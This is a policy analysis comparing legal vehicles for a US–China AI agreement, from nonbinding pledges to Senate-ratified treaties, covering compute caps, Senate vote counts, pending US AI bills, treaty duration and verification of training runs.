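A binding treaty on AI already exists, but it does very little about the dangers that worry these senators. The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on September 5, 2024. The ten signatories on the first day included the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. China did not take part in drafting the convention.

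Members of the convention must make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention applies to public authorities, but each member can choose whether to apply its rules directly to private companies or deal with those companies by other means. It excludes national defense, lets members exempt activities that protect their national security, and largely leaves out research on systems that are not yet in use. A secret military project or an unreleased frontier model could therefore fall outside it.

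The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe members. A year after the signing ceremony it had none, so it could not have taken effect before 2026. A party to the convention can leave on about three months' notice.

The Biden administration signed the convention but did not submit it to the Senate in its remaining four months. The Trump administration has been hostile to this kind of arrangement. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. The American signature still has some legal effect, because a signatory should not defeat a treaty's purpose while ratification is pending, but it is no reason to expect the United States to join.

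### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for an agreement led by the United States and China comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025, its researchers published a draft international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely.

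The draft would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of the estimated amount used for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Countries would also have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s under monitoring. Sixteen H100s, the largest group allowed without monitoring, perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% of their maximum speed, so they would need roughly five years to reach the training limit. Because better methods could produce dangerous models with less computing power, the draft would also restrict some kinds of AI research.

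The proposal focuses on limits, verification and enforcement, and does not specify how the United States would approve the agreement. Any approval procedure would have to include implementing legislation, since private companies own most of the chips and employ most of the AI researchers. Congress would have to outlaw much of the AI industry's current work. The proposal acknowledges that the political will for this does not yet exist.

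The agreement would have no end date. As in several nuclear treaties, a country could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, but it would have to give a year's notice. During that year it would be expected to help the other members confirm that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. If it refused, they could take action against it, including force as a last resort.

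These terms would discourage withdrawal far more than an ordinary notice period does, whether or not American law lets a president withdraw alone. They would also make the agreement much harder to approve, because senators would be accepting that other countries might act against the United States if it left. Other countries probably would not use force against either of the two leading members, since both have nuclear weapons.

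## Comparing the vehicles for a US–China AI agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty leaves open how the United States would approve it. The right vehicle depends on what the two governments promise, and especially on who would have to change their behavior.

An incident channel would require the least, because officials could run it themselves. Common testing would require each country to make its developers put new models through agreed safety tests before release. A cap on the largest training runs would require the most, because companies would have to give up models they want to build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by the institute's own researchers, proposes prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those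 between 10²² and 10²⁴. By the paper's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train its R1 model.

### The Senate from January 2027

An agreement that reaches Congress in 2027 will face a new Senate. By the Associated Press's count, Democrats will have 56 seats, including two held by senators who caucus with the party, and Republicans will have 44 (Hanson 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

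If all senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so a united Democratic caucus would need 11 Republicans. A statute approving the same agreement would in practice need 60 votes, so the caucus would need only four Republicans. GZERO Media's *Republicans regain control of the Senate* gave 60 as the threshold for most legislation after the 2024 election. The statute must also pass the House, which Democrats will control.

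Democrats may not be united. If six voted no, a treaty would need 17 Republican votes and a statute would need 10. Kondik (2026), in *The New Shape of the Senate*, counts 18 Democratic seats in states Trump won in 2024. Some of the senators in those seats may worry about looking soft on China, though a deal Trump negotiated himself would give them some protection. Others may like the idea of an agreement but distrust Trump's version.

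The 44 Republicans could block a treaty by themselves with ten votes to spare. They could also block a statute, but only if at least 41 of them opposed a president of their own party. That seems unlikely for an agreement Trump wanted badly, and research by Kreps and colleagues suggests that a Republican president would have an easier time with a treaty too. Still, a statute would need four Republican votes and a treaty would need 11, which is a large enough difference to affect which vehicle a president would choose.

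### What each vehicle would involve

| Vehicle | Votes in Congress | Time to take effect | Power over companies | Exit | Revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonbinding pledge | None | Days | Whatever existing law gives | Immediate | Officials can change it at any time |
| Sole executive agreement | None | Days or weeks | Whatever existing law gives | President alone, after any notice period | The two governments agree on new terms |
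| Agreement under advance statutory authority | None on the text, unless the statute provides for review | Weeks or months, once the authority exists | Whatever the authorizing statute gives | Usually the president alone | Officials can change it within the statute's limits |
| Agreement approved afterwards by both houses | A House majority and usually 60 senators | Months | As much as Congress puts in the same act | Probably the president alone, but domestic rules may survive | A new vote, unless Congress lets officials adjust the terms |
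| Article II treaty | 67 senators | Months or years | Often little without a separate law | In practice, the president alone | A new Senate vote, unless the treaty lets officials adjust the terms |

The times are rough guesses based on past agreements. SALT I took a little over four months from signature to entry into force, including votes in both houses of Congress. The Senate approved New START eight months after Obama signed it, and rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty three years after Clinton signed it.

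A pledge or a sole executive agreement should be enough for an incident channel. The Cold War hotline lasted for decades on an executive agreement, and a president can order most of what running a channel requires. A binding text would still be worth having if the two sides could agree on which incidents require a warning, because they could then argue from the same document rather than from separate summaries.

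It is harder to say which vehicle suits common tests. An administration can achieve a lot by pressuring companies. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump set up this fall, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. President Trump could promise China that American models will undergo certain tests and then press the companies to cooperate, but the next president could end that pressure without telling anyone.

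A president cannot safely promise a cap on AI training alone. A sole executive agreement might bind the United States under international law, but probably no existing statute lets a president forbid a private company to train a model, and the Supreme Court's tariff ruling suggests that judges would read emergency powers narrowly. If the cap also covered military models, it might count as an obligation to limit American arms, which requires a treaty or legislation under the same law that led Nixon to take SALT I to Congress.

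Advance authority is the least developed of the five options for AI, because Congress has passed no law like section 123, which covers nuclear cooperation, for AI agreements. Such a law would need 60 Senate votes, but only once. If it copied section 123's review procedure, each later agreement would need the support of only 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto.

### A worked example

Suppose a president can either sign a nonbinding pledge today or spend the next few months seeking Senate approval for a treaty with the same content. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the pledge has a 60% chance of holding until month 48, while the treaty has a 30% chance of approval and, if approved, a 90% chance of holding until then.

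| | Pledge | Treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes effect | 100% | 30% |
| Holds to month 48, if it takes effect | 60% | 90% |
| In force at month 48 | 60% | 27% |
| Takes effect but fails before month 48 | 40% | 3% |

The treaty is clearly the more credible promise once the Senate has approved it. But a president who wants an agreement to be in force in four years does better with the pledge unless the treaty's chance of approval rises above 67%.

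China might see it differently. Suppose the agreement is a cap, and that China gains 10 if it holds and loses 15 if the United States breaks it after China has given up its own largest training runs. The pledge is then worth nothing to China on average (6 − 6 = 0), while the treaty is worth 2.25 (2.7 − 0.45) if China waits for the Senate's vote before restraining itself. China risks less with an incident channel. If it still gains 10 but loses only 2 when the United States stops sending warnings, the pledge is worth 5.2 and the treaty 2.64.

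So even if the odds were the same for both, China might reasonably accept a quick pledge on the channel and insist on a Senate vote on the cap. In practice the odds would differ, because a cap would be harder to get through the Senate than a channel, and a pledge to observe a cap would probably be less likely to last.

The example also slightly overstates the treaty's advantage. Some of the gap between 60% and 90% might only reflect which agreements senators approve, in which case sending this promise to the Senate would not make it 90% safe. A treaty that takes eight months to approve also has no effect until then, which is a long time for a technology that companies update several times a year.

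### What the pending American bills would add

The US government can keep a promise about what companies will do only if it has power over them. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. In September, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Senate leaders in a letter that voluntary transparency would fall short without binding federal standards, and called for mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

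Three bills would supply some of that power, though none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could keep requiring strict tests after a president abandoned an agreement with China.

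The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it in July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. That version would require audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. It relies on independent verification organizations. In a June draft, these were government-licensed private bodies that would continually assess how well developers control catastrophic risks (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Officials might be able to make an agreed US–China test part of those assessments. But the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did poorly.

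Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, going by the date on the release carried by Targeted News Service. The Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The approval requirement fits well with common tests, since the regulator could refuse to approve a model that had not undergone them. It is less useful for models that a company keeps for its own research, because it applies only to release.

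The SAFE AI Act would do the most for an international agreement. Its sponsors, two Democrats and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19 that includes incident reporting and civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, require companies to set and observe limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models".

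Computing power is such an input. If the SAFE AI Act passed in that form, a president could agree to a training cap with China and have the Commerce Department impose it without asking Congress for another law. That would remove much of the risk of involuntary defection when the United States had to carry out the agreement.

The draft statute would offer less protection against a later administration changing its mind, because it lets officials set a cap but does not set one itself. A later administration could therefore raise or drop the cap without a vote. Congress could prevent this by writing the cap into the statute, but then officials could not lower it quickly either.

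Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to take effect, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the act became law in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028, four months before Trump leaves office. China would be relying on a power that Trump had barely used and his successor might not want. The bill has only one Republican backer so far, and it would need four Republican senators even if every Democrat supported it.

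### What China could offer in return

China could offer ratification by its legislature's Standing Committee. Because that committee approves whatever the Party leadership sends, an American negotiator should accept the offer but concede little in return.

Binding rules on Chinese companies would be worth more if the United States could see whether the companies followed them. For an incident channel, China could require its developers to report serious incidents within a fixed time, and could name the office that would pass the warning on. For common tests, it could use its planned AI law to cover models that developers use only internally, which its 2023 rules on generative AI leave out. For a cap, it could declare where its AI chips are and let inspectors check.

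The two governments could also coordinate the timing of these steps. China can probably legislate faster than the United States once its leaders have decided, so before opening its data centers it would want some assurance that Congress would act. Each side could pass a law that took effect only when the other's did. An American president would then have to certify that China had acted, which could cause a long delay, as it did with the 1985 nuclear agreement.

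Neither country could use its own laws to establish what the other was doing in secret. Scher and colleagues give special weight to each side's own efforts to check on the other, including intelligence gathering, power consumption data and whistleblowers. Making those checks easier, such as by agreeing not to hide data centers underground, might be the most useful thing China could offer, and it requires no legislation.

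### How long an agreement should last

A fixed cap on the computing power used in training runs becomes less restrictive as methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods triple the productivity of each computing operation every year. After five years, a company within the same cap could train a model as capable as one that would have taken 243 times as much computing power at the start. To hold capabilities steady, the two governments would have to cut the cap by two thirds each year. If safety research went well, they might instead want to raise it.

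Either way, any fixed numbers in a permanent agreement would soon be badly out of date. The governments could instead agree to a short term and then renegotiate. Koremenos's work on the coffee agreement suggests that a government may commit more seriously when it knows the terms will be renegotiated.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how an agreement of this kind should end. He found that none of the earlier treaties he reviewed, on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, set conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mostly covered early withdrawal by one member.

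Finke graded several possible conditions for relaxing a cap. In these grades, "accuracy" is how well a condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies with money at stake try to meet it by any means. "Sovereignty" is how much freedom the condition leaves each government to change its mind.

| Condition for relaxing or ending the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
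| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The grades are one researcher's judgments, but the pattern is plausible. A date is easy to check but unrelated to whether AI has become safe. Progress on safety is what everyone cares about, but nobody has agreed how to measure it. Counting incidents seems like a reasonable compromise, but it would give a government that wanted the cap lifted a reason to keep quiet about its own incidents, which would damage the incident channel. Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause incidents on purpose.

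He recommends a five-year agreement that would create a new organization to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it.

Finke based the notice period on an estimate of how quickly a country outside the agreement might catch up. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, so he reasoned that a member should be free to respond within that time. If every country capable of frontier AI had joined, he would not recommend a withdrawal clause.

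Four months' notice is short by the standards of other agreements, and much shorter than the year in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. A president who opposed the agreement could give notice on January 20, 2029, and withdraw the United States by late May. A longer period would protect China better against a new American president, but it would keep both countries bound if a third country raced ahead. I don't expect any legal form to resolve this, because a clause that lets an honest member respond to a third country also lets a member leave simply because it wants to.

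A five-year term would fit the American electoral calendar reasonably well. An agreement that took effect in mid-2027 would expire in mid-2032, so only one new president would take office during it. But companies that expected the cap to lapse could spend the last year stockpiling chips and preparing enormous training runs, and Finke notes that lobbyists could also organize around the renewal date.

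A treaty can be renewed without another Senate vote. New START allowed an extension of up to five years, which President Biden used in 2021. But Finke's plan would be harder on legislators, because they would approve the agreement before anyone had written the conditions for relaxing it. China could learn from the first vote that senators supported five years of restraint, but not that they would support the terms that came next, and senators might well insist on voting again.

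### Relative strength

This comparison assumes that both governments want an agreement. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, thinks a deal to govern AI development is extremely unlikely for now, whatever form it takes. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he puts American companies six months to a year ahead of their Chinese rivals, but China still believes it can overtake them. McGuire argues that both governments want to limit AI's dangers but care more about leading in AI.

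McGuire's evidence is the history of arms control. SALT II, START and New START set equal limits for two countries that were already roughly equal. He counts SALT I as balanced too, because an American lead in warheads made up for the Soviet lead in missiles. The INF Treaty did favor the United States, which eliminated 846 missiles while the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846. McGuire argues that Gorbachev accepted this because he had concluded his country could not afford to keep racing. He knows of no case in which a leading country gave up its overall advantage in a critical technology, or a trailing country accepted limits before it thought the race was lost.

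McGuire therefore wants Washington to convince Beijing that it cannot catch up. He thinks Beijing will want a deal that preserves the American lead only once it is convinced.

His argument applies well to a training cap. Under a shared limit, the country that was behind could catch up, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the disadvantages of their proposal. Senators who care about that lead have an obvious reason to vote no, and China would have the same reason to refuse a cap that preserved it.

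But his cases are few, and nearly all involve the same two countries. The 1963 test ban is also a doubtful example of parity, since the United States then had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. More importantly, a nuclear power that builds more missiles does not usually expect to lose control of them. American and Chinese leaders do not yet seem to believe strongly enough that the next generation of AI might escape their control. If they did, being ahead would be worth less, and either country might accept a limit while it still hoped to win.

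AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recommends almost the opposite of McGuire's approach. It notes that the superpowers signed arms agreements and set up hotlines while competing hard, and it calls for Washington to reassure Beijing that the US does not intend to destabilize China's government. The two views conflict less over an incident channel, because McGuire supports dialogue about risks and a channel does not require either country to give up its place in the race.

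Relative strength probably matters more than the vehicle in deciding whether a cap is possible, but the vehicle can still matter afterwards. If China accepted second place, it would be especially exposed to a later withdrawal by a stronger United States, so it might care more about how easily an American president could withdraw.

### Verification

Other skeptics doubt that China would keep an agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that even if China accepted meaningful limits, nobody could verify them and China would be unlikely to comply. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, holds that China strongly prefers international arms control for AI while building up its forces for goals fundamentally at odds with American ones (NIPP, 2026). The two accounts differ on whether China would sign, but both lead to the worry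 that the United States would be the only country observing the limit.

The Senate's approval gives China a reason to trust the United States, but Americans would still have to be able to detect a large training run to know whether China is keeping to the agreement.

Scher and colleagues think this is practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a few suppliers. The largest cluster they would leave unmonitored cost around $500,000 in 2025. They accept that the task gets harder as chips spread and methods improve. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence and suggests new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

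For a cap, verification matters more than the choice between a treaty and a pledge, because an unverifiable cap would be dangerous in either form. But verification has its own legal requirements, because inspectors need access. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law that opened private American chemical plants to international inspectors until October 1998. American AI data centers are also private property, so a pledge to allow inspections would depend on companies volunteering unless a statute backed it.

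Common tests fall somewhere in between. The two countries could exchange test questions and results without inspecting each other's computers, but China would have to rely on the American government's assurance that a company had tested the same model it was using. The evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies could make that assurance more credible.

### Combining vehicles

A government can use different vehicles for different commitments, and can change vehicles over time. The most obvious combination is a quick pledge to start the incident channel and perhaps some testing, followed by a statute from Congress that sets rules for companies once officials have learned what works.

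Whether the president should ask Congress for a statute depends on what happens if Congress refuses. The hypothetical pledge has a 60% chance of lasting to month 48. Suppose a statute has a 50% chance of passing and would raise this to 85%. If a failed vote lowered the pledge's chance to 50%, the overall chance would be 67.5%, so the president should ask. If a failed vote lowered it to 30%, because China concluded that the United States was about to give up, the overall chance would be 57.5%, so the president should not ask. Asking improves the overall chance only if the pledge would still have more than a 35% chance of lasting after a failed vote.

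Another problem with starting from a pledge is that both leaders can claim success and then have little reason to spend political effort on the harder part. The 2026 summits have already produced several announcements about AI but no rules for companies.

Congress could instead start with domestic law. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think it may be better to regulate at home first and then expand the rules into an international arrangement. They had earlier published a scenario in which international coordination came before serious domestic regulation. They argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models available to copy would be less capable and there would be fewer advanced methods to steal.

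Passing domestic legislation before negotiating would give an American promise the strongest support at home, since the regulator and its powers would already exist. It would also show China which limits Congress was willing to impose. However, China would have less reason to make concessions in exchange for limits the United States had already placed on its companies. Congress could keep some bargaining power by setting modest limits at first and authorizing stricter ones only if China matched them.

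Congress could pass an AI counterpart to section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. It would set minimum conditions for any agreement, such as inspections, a maximum term and a right to suspend the limits if China cheated, and the president could negotiate within them. Passing it would take 60 senators, who would have to agree on conditions for a technology that might look very different by the time the conditions were used. Loose conditions would allow for that change, but a foreign government would learn little from the vote, while strict ones might leave the president unable to sign anything China would accept.

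For a cap, a joint resolution modeled on the one for SALT I looks more promising than a treaty. Both houses would approve an agreement lasting about five years, and the same act would give the regulator power to enforce the limit and adjust it within a stated range. That would require the votes of perhaps four Republican senators instead of 11. A later president could probably still give notice and withdraw. If Congress had sensibly tied the domestic limit to China's compliance, that president could also free American companies from it just by declaring that China had cheated. Congress could make that harder by requiring published evidence or a vote before the domestic limit lapsed, but American companies might then remain bound for some months after China had stopped complying.
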